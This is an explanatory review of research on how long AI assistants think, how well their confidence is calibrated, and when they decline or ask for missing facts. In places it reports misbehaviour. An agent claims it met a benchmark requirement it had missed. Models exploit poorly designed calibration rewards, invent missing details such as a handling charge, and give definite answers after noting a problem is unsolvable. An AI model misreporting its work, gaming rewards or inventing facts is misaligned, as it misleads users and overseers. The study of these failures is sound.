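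Each benchmark's own grading provided the check. Programmers may have something similar if their software comes with good tests. An agent's own checking is a weaker substitute. In one Terminal-Bench task about designing DNA sequences, Sol reported in its highest-effort run that it had met a numerical requirement, but the grading program showed that it had not. If Sol had been deciding for itself whether to escalate, it would have stopped there.

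### Why uncertainty is a poor guide

Without an outside check, an assistant could use its own confidence to decide whether to think, answering directly when it was sure and thinking when it wasn't. Ding, Yang and Liu (2026) tested this in *ThinkJev* on 8,359 decisions with a fixed set of options, such as which department should get a customer's message, which of several dates comes first, or which of four chess moves is best. They read the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the letters labeling the options (A, B, C and so on).

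Their main model, Qwen3.5-27B, was right 62.2 percent of the time when it always answered directly and 82.7 percent when it always thought first. They then had it think only when its confidence in the direct answer fell below a threshold, which they chose on separate examples to keep accuracy within about a point of always thinking. It reached 81.6 percent, but it still thought before 62.4 percent of the decisions and used 81 percent of the reasoning tokens that always thinking required. All four models they tested missed the target the researchers had set in advance, which was to think before no more than half of the decisions.

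A model can be unsure about a question that thinking won't help it answer. The confidence rule, which sends questions for more thought when the model's confidence is low, sent 97.8 percent of the chess puzzles, but thinking raised accuracy on them only from 40.4 to 45.8 percent. It also sent nearly all the date comparisons, where thinking raised accuracy from 35.5 to 99.0 percent. The model's low confidence looked much the same in both cases. Over the whole test, thinking corrected 1,971 wrong answers, made 260 right answers wrong, and left nearly 1,200 errors uncorrected.

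The same weakness appears when He and Feng split the results of their two-model experiment by difficulty. On grade-school word problems, sending the least confident answers to the slow model raised accuracy from 60.20 to 61.04 percent, slightly more than their trained controller did. On harder problems, the confidence rule lowered accuracy from 35.60 to 35.40 percent, while the controller, which estimates the gain from using the slow model, raised it to 36.88. But the controller used enough extra tokens that always giving the quick answer scored slightly higher on He and Feng's own measure, which subtracts a penalty for token use.

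Ding and colleagues did find an improvement that takes little compute. They asked the model whether it could make each decision at a glance, and used its replies to rank the decisions. On three of the four models, this was a better guide to where thinking would help than confidence in the answer, and on the fourth the two were about equal. The question is about whether thinking is needed, which is closer to what the assistant has to decide. But the best method for Qwen3.5-27B still achieved less than half of the improvement over random choice that choosing with hindsight would give.

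Confidence is more useful for finding a smaller group of answers that are safe to give without thinking. When Ding and colleagues set a confidence threshold to keep errors among these answers below 5 percent, Qwen3.5-27B could make about a quarter of the decisions without thinking, and 3.9 percent of those were wrong. For Qwen3.5-9B, no threshold passed the test.

### Stopping once the answer is confident

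A model can also start thinking and decide along the way when to stop. Ding and colleagues interrupted each line of reasoning at set points, from 128 to 2,048 tokens, and recorded the answer the model would have given. The model stopped if its confidence had reached the threshold. Accuracy was 81.6 percent, the same as when the model decided in advance whether to think. Stopping along the way used 72 percent as many tokens as always thinking, while deciding in advance used 81 percent.

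The method saves a useful but limited amount of thinking. Thinking stopped early on about four in ten of the decisions that needed it. Qwen3.8-27B, which already thinks for less than half as long, stopped early on only one in eight, so the method saved it almost no thinking.

Measuring a model's confidence partway through works better than measuring it at the start because by then the reasoning has had time to change the answer. However, accuracy rose only from 61.8 to 62.7 percent over the first 256 tokens, before reaching 77.4 percent by 1,024 tokens and 81.4 percent by 2,048. A model that looked only one step ahead, comparing stopping immediately with thinking for another 256 tokens, would have found almost no benefit and stopped too early.

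The method also depends on correcting the model's confidence, which grew faster than its accuracy as it thought. Ding and colleagues made a separate correction for each stopping point, using thousands of decisions with known answers. A company that sorts support tickets may have a similar collection, but a general assistant might get any question, so it has no collection that matches its questions as closely.

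Models may reason past their best answer if nothing stops them. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) tracked six open models through their reasoning and found that accuracy ended, on average, between 6 and 13 percentage points below its peak. Picking the peak afterward from noisy measurements accounts for part of that drop, and a model would not have known when it had reached the peak. In Ding and colleagues' test, however, accuracy was highest at the end.

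### How irrelevant text shortens thinking

The amount of thinking can also change for reasons unrelated to the question. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five models the same problems alone, after a long passage of Shakespeare, as the second question in a conversation, and alongside another problem in the same message. The models wrote up to 74 percent fewer reasoning tokens in the last three conditions than when given the problems alone.

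Shorter reasoning sometimes did little harm. When GPQA questions came second in a conversation, Gemini 3 Flash cut its reasoning from 12,927 tokens to 3,334, and its accuracy fell only from 89.6 to 88.7 percent. At 69 tokens a second, that would save more than two minutes. But when the questions came after text from Shakespeare, gpt-oss-120b cut its reasoning by about two-thirds, and its accuracy fell from 78.3 to 57.6 percent. On a set of olympiad mathematics problems, most of the loss in accuracy was on the medium and hard ones.

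The models understood the task. Qwen3-32B, one that the researchers examined closely, briefly mentioned the irrelevant text in its reasoning and dismissed it. It used nearly as many tokens as usual to reach its first candidate answer, but its reasoning after that point, where a model normally checks its work, was 36 percent shorter.

To test whether the surrounding text was responsible, Rodionov and colleagues took reasoning that was almost finished, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model write them again. The model ended its reasoning 21 percent of the time when it saw only the problem, and 46 percent of the time when 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text came first. The added text also made it less likely to write words such as "wait" or "alternatively." Given identical reasoning, the model chose the highest confidence rating 62.0 percent of the time without the added text and 90.4 percent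 with it. An assistant that stopped thinking at a fixed level of confidence would therefore tend to stop sooner in a conversation with a lot of irrelevant text, whether or not its answer was right.

Asking for more effort only partly helped. A prompt demanding maximum effort made gpt-oss-120b write 14 percent more tokens after the Shakespeare, but its accuracy fell slightly. It still wrote only about half as many tokens as it did with the same prompt and no Shakespeare. The prompt raised Gemma 4 31B's accuracy from 67.0 to 70.9 percent. The researchers also trained a small model on examples with irrelevant text added. Its reasoning returned to almost its normal length, but its accuracy remained a couple of points below normal, so the restored checking was less effective.

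These distractions are artificial, and an earlier conversation is often relevant to the next question. Still, the results suggest that tests on isolated problems overstate how much a model thinks at the same setting late in a long chat. A user with a hard, self-contained question may get a better answer by starting a new chat.

### What a model can tell before, during and after an attempt

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, 2025) found that, before attempting a task, most models predicted their own success better than chance, but all were overconfident. *Blind Spots* (2026) measured GLM-5.2's overconfidence on Terminal-Bench 2.1 at 15 percentage points. An overconfident model told to pick the lowest effort that will work is likely to pick too low. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that agents also underestimate how many tokens they will use,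 which would bias them toward too much effort. Even an accurate forecast that low effort will fail does not show whether high effort would succeed.

Once a model has started a task, it has more evidence about how the attempt is going, but its own judgment may not improve. Barkan found that several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through long tasks, and *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) concludes that a model's stated confidence can't be relied on to stop its faulty reasoning. A separate program may make better use of the same evidence. In *Ares* (2026), a small trained model sets the effort for an agent's next step based on the agent's latest result and progress so far. This used up to 52.7 percent fewer reasoning tokens than constant high effort, and the agent succeeded nearly as often.

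A model tends to approve its own answer even when it can examine the finished work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), one agent put its chance of success at 77 percent on tasks where its actual success rate was 22 percent. Estimates tended to be more accurate when agents were asked to look for bugs in the work rather than judge whether it was right. Running the software's tests would be better still, because a test can fail no matter how confident the agent is. A user who asks whether two medicines are safe together has no such test to run, so the decision to think again depends on how well the assistant can judge its own quick answer.

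## Whether fast answers are overconfident

A model that overestimates its quick answers will think too rarely. In the running example, a model that gave its 2-second answer a 90 percent chance of being right instead of 80 would answer at once, even when an error would waste half an hour.

### How to read a model's confidence

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for its stated confidence, a percentage or phrase that it gives along with its answer. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, had models choose from ten levels ranging from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". This works with any model, including those whose inner workings a company keeps private.

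Before writing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token it could write next. If the token probability of "B" in a multiple-choice question is 85 percent, that is a measure of the model's confidence in B. This method is harder to apply to free-form answers, because the same fact can be worded in many ways.

Researchers can also ask a model the same question several times and count how often its answers agree. If seven out of ten match, they can estimate its confidence at 70 percent. But this takes ten times the computation, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will look certain.

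### Scoring ten answers

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It states 90 percent confidence in five answers and gets four of them right. It states 60 percent confidence in the other five and gets two right.

*Calibration error* is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, with larger groups given more weight. Here the gaps are 10 and 20 percentage points, so the calibration error is 0.15.

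The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between each answer's confidence and its outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A right answer at 90 percent confidence scores 0.01, and a wrong one scores 0.81. The ten answers average 0.225.

If the model had instead stated 60 percent confidence in all ten answers, its calibration error would be zero, because six of the ten are right. The Brier score would rise slightly, to 0.24, and the confidence ratings would not help anyone tell the right answers from the wrong ones. Researchers therefore often also report *discrimination*, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.71 for the first set of ratings and 0.5, which is chance level, for the second. An assistant that chooses which questions to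 think about needs good discrimination, because a model that is equally confident about everything would make the same choice every time.

### No thinking against some thinking

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same base models, using six sets of questions. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. Two of the sets were trivia and other factual questions, on which reasoning barely changes accuracy, so the improvement didn't come only from getting more answers right. On the trivia questions, an ordinary Qwen model was right 72 percent of the time but put more than 80 percent of its answers in the confidence levels centered on 85 and 95 percent.

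These comparisons don't quite show what happens to fast answers, because the ordinary models also worked step by step before answering. A better test used a single model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Yoon and colleagues cut off its reasoning before it began, and in another condition they edited the reasoning to remove the passages where the model considered alternatives or went back on a step. These are the results on the trivia questions:

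| Reasoning before the answer | Accuracy | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.78 |
| Without alternatives or backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.73 |
| None | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.69 |

The direct answers were only three points less accurate, but their calibration error was more than three times as large. On the other factual set, calibration error was 0.359 without reasoning and 0.195 with it. Only 46 percent of the direct answers on that set were right, so an error of 0.359 almost certainly means the model was overconfident. Calibration was no better with the edited reasoning than with no reasoning, which suggests that considering other answers matters more than writing at length.

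Yoon and colleagues also switched another model, Qwen3-32B, between its thinking and non-thinking modes, and report that calibration error on the trivia questions fell from 0.207 to 0.063 with thinking. However, every benchmark figure for Qwen3 with thinking in the main tables is identical to the figure for a different model, QwQ, so one set is probably a copying mistake. If the Qwen3 figures are correct, they are excellent evidence. Without Qwen3, the reasoning models still won 27 of 30 comparisons.

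*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result with 11 models and a preregistered plan. In one test, a model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at which they will die, and states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the true chance. Five reasoning models had an average calibration error of 0.037, against 0.150 for six chat models. The chat models also adjusted less to difficulty. Each time the best possible guess became 10 points less likely to succeed, their overconfidence grew by about 7 points, compared with less than 2 for the reasoning models. The two groups differ in more than reasoning, since the chat models include some small and old ones.

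### Two studies that seem to disagree

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) conclude in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* that longer reasoning makes models overconfident. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 300 statements from United Nations climate reports and had it guess whether scientists had labeled their confidence in each one as low, medium, high or very high. They varied the model's thinking budget from 0 to 24,576 tokens. As the budget rose from 0 to 384 tokens, the model's average guess went from 6 to 21 percent too high.

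However, this test is about the scientists' confidence, not the model's. A model that guesses "very high" may be quite unsure that the label is right. A little thinking led Gemini to overstate how settled the science was, which is a real fault, but the results don't show whether it became too sure of its answers. Accuracy also fell and then recovered, from 41.7 percent with no thinking to 35.7 percent at 768 tokens and back to 41.7 percent at the maximum. Its peak was 45.0 percent. With web search, the model reached 88.3 percent, so it mainly lacked information.

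*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) examines a model's confidence in its own answers. Hiremath and Hiremath gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, 47 trick questions under four prompts, which ranged from "answer directly" to solving the problem in several ways and checking the result. The average confidence in this table is calculated from their other figures.

| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence | Published calibration error |
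|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 95.4% | 49.3 points | 4.4 points |
| Light | 73.2% | 98.1% | 24.9 points | 10.4 points |
| Medium | 65.3% | 98.9% | 33.6 points | 5.0 points |
| Heavy | 73.9% | 98.4% | 24.5 points | 1.5 points |

The model was most overconfident when it didn't reason, although the paper's subtitle says that reasoning induces overconfidence. It was nearly certain under every prompt, and reasoning made it right more often. The argument for drift rests largely on the calibration errors in the last column, which can't be correct. Under the paper's formula, calibration error must be at least as large as the overall gap between confidence and accuracy, but it is smaller in every row. The gap widened between light and medium reasoning, but Hiremath and Hiremath estimate that each setting had only 40 to 50 usable answers, so the drop in accuracy amounts to three or four questions.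 More than half of all responses were unusable, often because they lacked a readable confidence figure.

So neither study contradicts the finding that models are more overconfident when they answer directly than when they reason first. Better contrary evidence comes from questions that have no definite answer. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) found that models recognized such questions 77.1 percent of the time when they answered directly, 66.5 percent with the shortest reasoning and 62.1 percent with the longest. Results on ordinary questions showed almost no change. Reasoning about a question with no definite answer may convince a model that it has one.

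### Some thinking against a great deal

It is much less clear that thinking longer improves calibration in a model that already thinks. When Yoon and colleagues forced models to continue by adding "Wait," to the end of their reasoning, calibration did not reliably improve. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found no consistent link between the length of a model's reasoning and its confidence.

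Studies disagree about whether higher effort helps. In *QuantSightBench* (2026), models forecast quantities by giving a range that should contain the true value. Higher effort generally improved the ranges, though it did little for GPT-5.1. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), effort had no consistent effect. The models gave ranges that should have contained the true value 95 percent of the time, but no model's ranges contained it more than 44 percent of the time at any effort level. Models without reasoning were about as overconfident. Raising effort therefore doesn't reliably correct a model's confidence, even where it improves the answer.

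Some of the disagreement may come from how confidence was measured. Yoon and colleagues found that models' stated confidence became steadily more accurate as they reasoned. Ding and colleagues, who used token probabilities, found that confidence exceeded accuracy. Reasoning can make token probabilities misleading, because by the end the model is mostly restating a conclusion it has already reached. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a small Qwen model in thinking mode was on average less uncertain about its tokens when its reasoning contained an error.

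### Confidence before reasoning

An assistant's confidence after thinking can help a user decide how far to trust its answer, but by then the user has already waited. To choose an effort level, the assistant needs a confidence estimate before it writes its first reasoning token, when it has the least information.

In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models at Cohere Labs to state their confidence twice, before thinking and after answering. The first figure should predict how often the model solves similar problems, since it has no answer to judge yet, and the second should predict whether the particular answer it wrote is correct.

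During training, the model answers each problem 32 times. If 24 answers are right, the target for its first estimate is 75 percent in all 32 attempts. The target for its second estimate is 100 percent if that attempt's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward for each estimate shrinks with the square of the estimate's distance from its target. The model also gets rewards for a right answer and for the correct format.

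The first estimate was hard to train. If the model gives nearly the same figure in all 32 attempts, the rewards for that figure barely differ, and differences in the other rewards outweigh them. The model then ended up giving only a handful of different estimates. Finlay and colleagues avoided this by starting with a stage that rewarded only the first estimate and the format. This stage took 400 of the 500 training steps for a 7-billion-parameter model and 100 for a 30-billion-parameter one.

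On mathematics problems, the smaller model's calibration error fell from 0.208 to 0.028, about half that of the best rival method, with accuracy about a point below that of a model trained only to be right. But those scores are for the estimate after thinking. The averages for the estimate before thinking are less encouraging:

| Model and test | Before thinking, if the answer was right | Before thinking, if it was wrong | After thinking, if right | After thinking, if wrong |
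|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, mathematics | 79% | 63% | 84% | 55% |
| 30B, mathematics | 94% | 91% | 87% | 65% |
| 30B, graduate-level science | 89% | 89% | 65% | 50% |
| 30B, obscure facts | 88% | 88% | 53% | 44% |

The larger model's confidence before answering barely predicted which questions it would get right. On the obscure facts, it predicted an 88 percent success rate but got only about 5 percent right. Thinking roughly halved its confidence, which was still far too high. The smaller model predicted its success better on mathematics, perhaps because its first stage of training was longer, so training may be part of the problem.

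Even a perfect first estimate would not be enough to decide how long to think, because it predicts success *with* thinking. If that estimate is 92 percent, the quick answer might be right 80 percent of the time or 91 percent of the time, and only the first case is likely to be worth a 40-second wait. Ding and colleagues found that confidence in the quick answer alone isn't enough either. A model could learn to give both estimates. The training method of Kim and colleagues already measures how often a model succeeds on each question with and without thinking, and these two success rates could serve as the targets.

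Once a model has begun to think, its confidence becomes a better guide to whether more thinking would help. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) found that the average benefit of further reasoning fell sharply as confidence rose. Very early confidence may be misleading, though. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) found that models tended to be highly confident near the start when they took a shortcut to the answer, while their confidence grew more gradually when they reasoned soundly.

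### Rewarding honest confidence

Ordinary training on right and wrong answers gives a model no reason to report its confidence honestly. In 2025, Mehul Damani and colleagues proposed a reward that does. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, write it as

reward = *z* − (*c* − *z*)²

where *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* is the stated confidence. The second term is the Brier score of a single answer. If a model has an 80 percent chance of being right and says so, its average reward is 0.64. If it claims to be certain, or says 60 percent, the average drops to 0.60.

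The first term is essential because, with the Brier term alone, a model could give a deliberately wrong answer, state zero confidence and receive a perfect score of 0, while an honest attempt with an 80 percent chance of success would average −0.16. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove that Damani's reward removes this incentive, and they show that models do exploit badly designed rewards on real datasets. Doubling the weight on the Brier term would bring the incentive back whenever the model's chance of success was below half.

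Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that favor overconfidence or underconfidence, and the models trained with them tended to err in the same direction. Developers of an assistant that uses its confidence to decide when to think could choose the direction based on whether needless waits or avoidable errors harm its users more.

A well-designed reward may still leave a model unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with Damani's reward and found that calibration error fell but discrimination did not improve. Before training, the model gave confidence below 50 percent in fewer than 5 percent of its responses. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model tries, so the model had few chances to learn when low confidence is right. Wang and colleagues therefore first show the model examples spread evenly over the whole range of confidence.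 If it solves a question in 30 of 50 attempts, they label its right answers 80 percent and its wrong ones 30 percent. This improved both calibration and discrimination for all five training methods they tried. However, discrimination did improve when Finlay and colleagues trained their own models with a version of Damani's reward.

A single reward for the whole response also trains the reasoning and the confidence estimate together. If a model reasons well, gets the right answer and then states 20 percent confidence, the low reward discourages the good reasoning along with the bad estimate. Finlay and colleagues describe two methods from 2026, DCPO and CoCA, that apply the reward for correctness only to the tokens that produce the answer and the reward for calibration only to those that state the confidence. CoCA also has the model state its confidence before the answer. When Finlay and colleagues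 tried a simplified version without separate rewards, the 30-billion-parameter model's calibration error on mathematics was only 0.023, but its discrimination was 0.51. It had learned to state nearly the same confidence every time, like the model that rated all ten answers at 60 percent.

### Confidence as commitment

A model's stated confidence may reflect its commitment to an answer more than an estimate of whether the answer is correct. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence without knowing what would come next. Each model then saw its own answer again and chose whether to send it to a fictitious user or reply "I don't know."

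The ratings predicted that choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right. The difference averaged 0.16 on the same scale as discrimination, where 0.5 is chance. It was about as large in models that reasoned first as in those that did not. Token probabilities showed no such difference on average.

This could have a harmless explanation. If a model withholds every answer it rates below some level, its ratings will predict its choices very well even if they are honest estimates of correctness. Kumaran therefore took the stated confidence of the four models without reasoning and removed the part that token probabilities could account for. What remained still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer, but on average it predicted whether the answer was right no better than chance. This makes the harmless explanation much less likely but doesn't rule it out, because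 token probabilities are an imperfect measure of the evidence for an answer.

A high confidence rating on a fast answer is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right. If a user asks whether two medicines are safe together and the assistant replies within two seconds that they certainly are, "certainly" may mean little more than that the model would stick to its answer. This is an inference, because Kumaran measured confidence ratings, not wording. Hedged wording may be no more informative. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that training models to think makes them express uncertainty more often in their reasoning, but that these expressions often fail to predict errors.

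In the models that didn't reason, token probabilities distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones better than stated confidence did, with a discrimination of 0.62 to 0.80 against 0.51 to 0.68. In the reasoning models, they lost that advantage. Users have only an answer's wording to go on, but a company that runs its own model can read the token probabilities and could use them to soften the wording of a doubtful answer.

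## When the model should decline or ask instead

Sometimes an assistant is unsure because it lacks a fact that no amount of reasoning will supply. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner whose vet has prescribed 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram, and who asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. The assistant can ask for the weight or say that it can't work out the dose without it.

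OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that accuracy will never reach 100 percent, regardless of a model's size or its ability to search and reason, because some real-world questions are unanswerable.

### Chow's rule

In 1970, C. K. Chow of IBM analyzed when a pattern-recognition system, such as a machine that reads printed pages, should refuse to identify a character and leave it for a person to inspect. Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints the paper. Chow's rule is to answer only if the most likely answer has a probability of at least 1 − *t*, where

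*t* = (cost of refusing − cost of a right answer) / (cost of an error − cost of a right answer)

Suppose a wrong answer wastes 30 minutes of a user's time. If the assistant says "I don't know", the user spends 7.5 minutes finding the answer elsewhere. A right answer wastes no time, so *t* is 7.5/30, or 0.25, and the assistant should answer only if it is at least 75 percent sure.

The same threshold can be written as a scoring rule. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 3. A model that is 80 percent sure averages 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points by answering, so it should answer. At 70 percent it averages 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 and should decline. At 75 percent the two choices have the same average score. The matching penalty is the threshold divided by one minus the threshold, so a 90 percent threshold needs a penalty of 9.

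For this user, the 40-second answer that is right 92 percent of the time is still better than declining, because the user loses an average of 184 seconds with the answer and 450 if the assistant declines. On the nearly hopeless question, which the assistant gets right at most 4 percent of the time, the user loses more than 1,700 seconds on average with either a quick or a slow answer. The assistant should therefore decline that question without thinking for 40 seconds first.

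Chow's rule is the best possible only when the probabilities are exact, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that errors in the probabilities worsen the trade-off between mistakes and refusals. But a system only has to determine whether the probability is above the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if the threshold is 80 percent, it doesn't matter whether the true figure is above 88 or above 96. Overconfidence does harm when it moves a model's estimate from below the threshold to above it. A model that is 90 percent confident but right only 70 percent of the time will answer when it should decline, and will lose 0.2 points per answer on average under the scoring above.

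### How grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that under this scoring a model should never decline to answer, because a guess might earn a point and cannot lose one. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew, and it gave a different wrong date each time.

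Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine, including GPQA and SWE-bench, give no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, may still score an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented facts. Developers choose models and training methods partly by these scores, so they tend to keep models that guess. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answers almost everything and is wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini often declines to answer and makes far fewer errors.

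Their remedy is to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can adjust its caution accordingly. (The 2025 paper prints the penalty for a 75 percent confidence threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested this in a follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, using SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models declined more often as the stated threshold rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 all four still scored below zero, which is worse than they would have scored by declining every question.

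They also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and declines if the two answers disagree. It reduced errors, but it also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would drop it. When the question stated the scoring, the safeguard improved the score at every penalty. (With no penalty, where the model must always answer, it picked the better of its two answers instead.)

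The argument about incentives is sound, since it is simple arithmetic. But the SimpleQA experiment doesn't settle whether grading is the main reason models guess, because it changed the instructions and not the training. The low scores also show that telling a model the stakes isn't enough if it misjudges its own chances of being right.

### Reasoning training and AbstentionBench

Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code uses much the same grading, so it might make models less willing to decline. Kirichenko and colleagues at Meta tested this with AbstentionBench, which combines 20 sets of questions, including over 35,000 that are unanswerable. An unanswerable question may have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, concern events after the model's training, leave out a necessary detail, or not make clear what the user wants. For three of the sets, the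 researchers deleted everything before the final question in ordinary mathematics and science problems.

A response counts as abstention if it avoids a definite answer by saying "I don't know", explaining what is wrong with the question, or asking for more information. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, labeled each response, and its labels matched human labels 88 percent of the time. The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained.

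The researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were trained from. The reasoning models abstained 24 percent less on average. They were worse at abstaining even in mathematics and science, where their training had made them more accurate on answerable questions. Raising the reasoning budget of one of them, s1.1, from 512 to 4,096 tokens made it more accurate still, but it abstained about as often as before on one set of mathematics problems and less often on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 at different effort levels were mixed.

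Two pairs of models are a small sample, and the models are now old. However, a 2026 study, described below, found the same gap across six pairs of small and medium-sized open models. *EARS* (2026) raises a more lasting concern, which is that artificially altered questions may not resemble the ones users ask. Users often leave out a detail such as a dog's weight, but they rarely send a mathematics problem with its first paragraph missing.

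### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

The reasoning models in AbstentionBench often expressed doubt while reasoning and then gave a definite answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, examined how this happens. They gave five open reasoning models mathematics problems that had been made unsolvable and told the models to reply "I don't know" if information was missing.

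In some cases the models failed by inventing the missing information. One model, asked how much a shopper would save on an appliance, added a $9.99 handling charge that the problem never mentioned. In other cases the models repeated the same reasoning until they reached the 10,000-token limit, sometimes after writing that the problem lacked information.

Liu and colleagues then interrupted the failed attempts at various points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the circling cases, the model correctly declined at one of these points. It could often explain what was missing too, but the prompt for that explanation had already told it that the question was unanswerable. The models' internal activity provides firmer evidence. A simple classifier trained on it could tell answerable from unanswerable questions, and for most models it was more than 80 percent accurate by the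 end of the reasoning. The models therefore had information about whether a question was answerable, but it did not determine the reply. For this reason, *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) uses separate rates for detecting a missing condition and for abstaining.

These failures also waste the user's time. R1-Distill-Llama-8B declined only 17 percent of the unsolvable problems and wrote an average of 5,088 tokens on each, compared with 3,446 on solvable ones. At 69 tokens a second, the user would wait 74 seconds, usually for an invented answer or none. Liu and colleagues used their classifier to monitor the reasoning. When it flagged a question as unanswerable, they inserted an instruction encouraging the model to abstain. The model then declined 61 percent of the unsolvable problems and used less than half as many tokens on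 them.

### Rewarding a model for stopping

In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) tried to train the same behavior into the model. They first studied people, recruiting 126 participants and analyzing data from the 83 who passed an attention check. Each person judged whether six questions were answerable, then typed an answer or said what was missing. People spent about as long on the unanswerable questions as on the answerable ones, and took longer when a question was worth more points.

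Reasoning models abstained less reliably than people did, and their reasoning was at least as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. The models typically mentioned the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning. The rest did not supply that information, and gave the model more opportunity to settle on an assumption, such as a typical number of students on a campus.

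The researchers' reward, called SURE, penalizes this remainder:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if correct, 0 if not) − 0.5 × (*n* − *k*)/*n*

Here *n* is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and *k* is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. A separate model finds *k*. If there is no such sentence, the last term is zero. Declining counts as correct when the question is unanswerable.

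A model that notices the gap in its 10th sentence and declines after 40 sentences in all earns a reward of 0.625. Declining after 12 sentences would have earned 0.92, and guessing after 40 only 0.125. A correct response always earns at least 0.5 and an incorrect one at most 0.5, so the model can't gain by being brief and wrong. It could gain by delaying its first mention of the gap, or by never mentioning it. The researchers checked for delay and found that the models mostly shortened what they wrote after the first mention.

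They trained three models with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion on a mixture of questions, about 60 percent of them unanswerable. For comparison, they also trained the same models with two other rewards, one for correctness alone and one for correctness minus a penalty for length. The table's token counts are averages over all four models. Its percentages are for the three smaller models on AbstentionBench, leaving out subjective questions and questions with false premises.

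| Reward in training | Reasoning tokens on unanswerable questions | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 1,261 | 69% | 72% |
| Correctness only | 1,170 | 85% | 69% |
| Correctness minus length | 243 | 84% | 64% |
| SURE | 591 | 77% | 72% |

The paper's abstract lists SURE's average gain in abstention as 14.7 percent. The results section lists a rise of 0.175, which may be an average over all three rewards.

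Most of the improvement in declining seems to come from giving credit for it, as Kalai and colleagues would predict, and not from rewarding brevity. Brevity could plausibly help, because a model that stops soon after detecting missing information has less opportunity to invent it. But the models trained on correctness alone declined slightly more often than the models with a length penalty, while writing almost five times as much. SURE also shortens the wait from about 18 seconds to 9 at 69 tokens a second, without the loss of accuracy that came with the plain length penalty.

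SURE also left the smaller models more responsive to the user. When a prompt said the task was very important and asked for detailed reasoning, they wrote 354 more tokens on unanswerable questions, compared with 103 more for the models with a length penalty. That matters for an assistant that is supposed to think longer when asked.

### Four replies to the dog owner

Suppose the assistant has no idea what the dog weighs, so a guess gives a safe dose only one time in ten. Even with the right weight, it makes a mistake 1 percent of the time. Suppose also that a wrong dose is as bad as losing ten hours, and that the owner needs 20 seconds to read and answer a question, or 15 minutes to reach the vet. These figures are invented, but the ranking doesn't depend on them much.

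| What the assistant does | Average loss in seconds |
|---|---|
| Guesses a weight and answers in 2 seconds | 32,402 |
| Thinks for 40 seconds, then guesses | 32,440 |
| Asks what the dog weighs, then answers | 384 |
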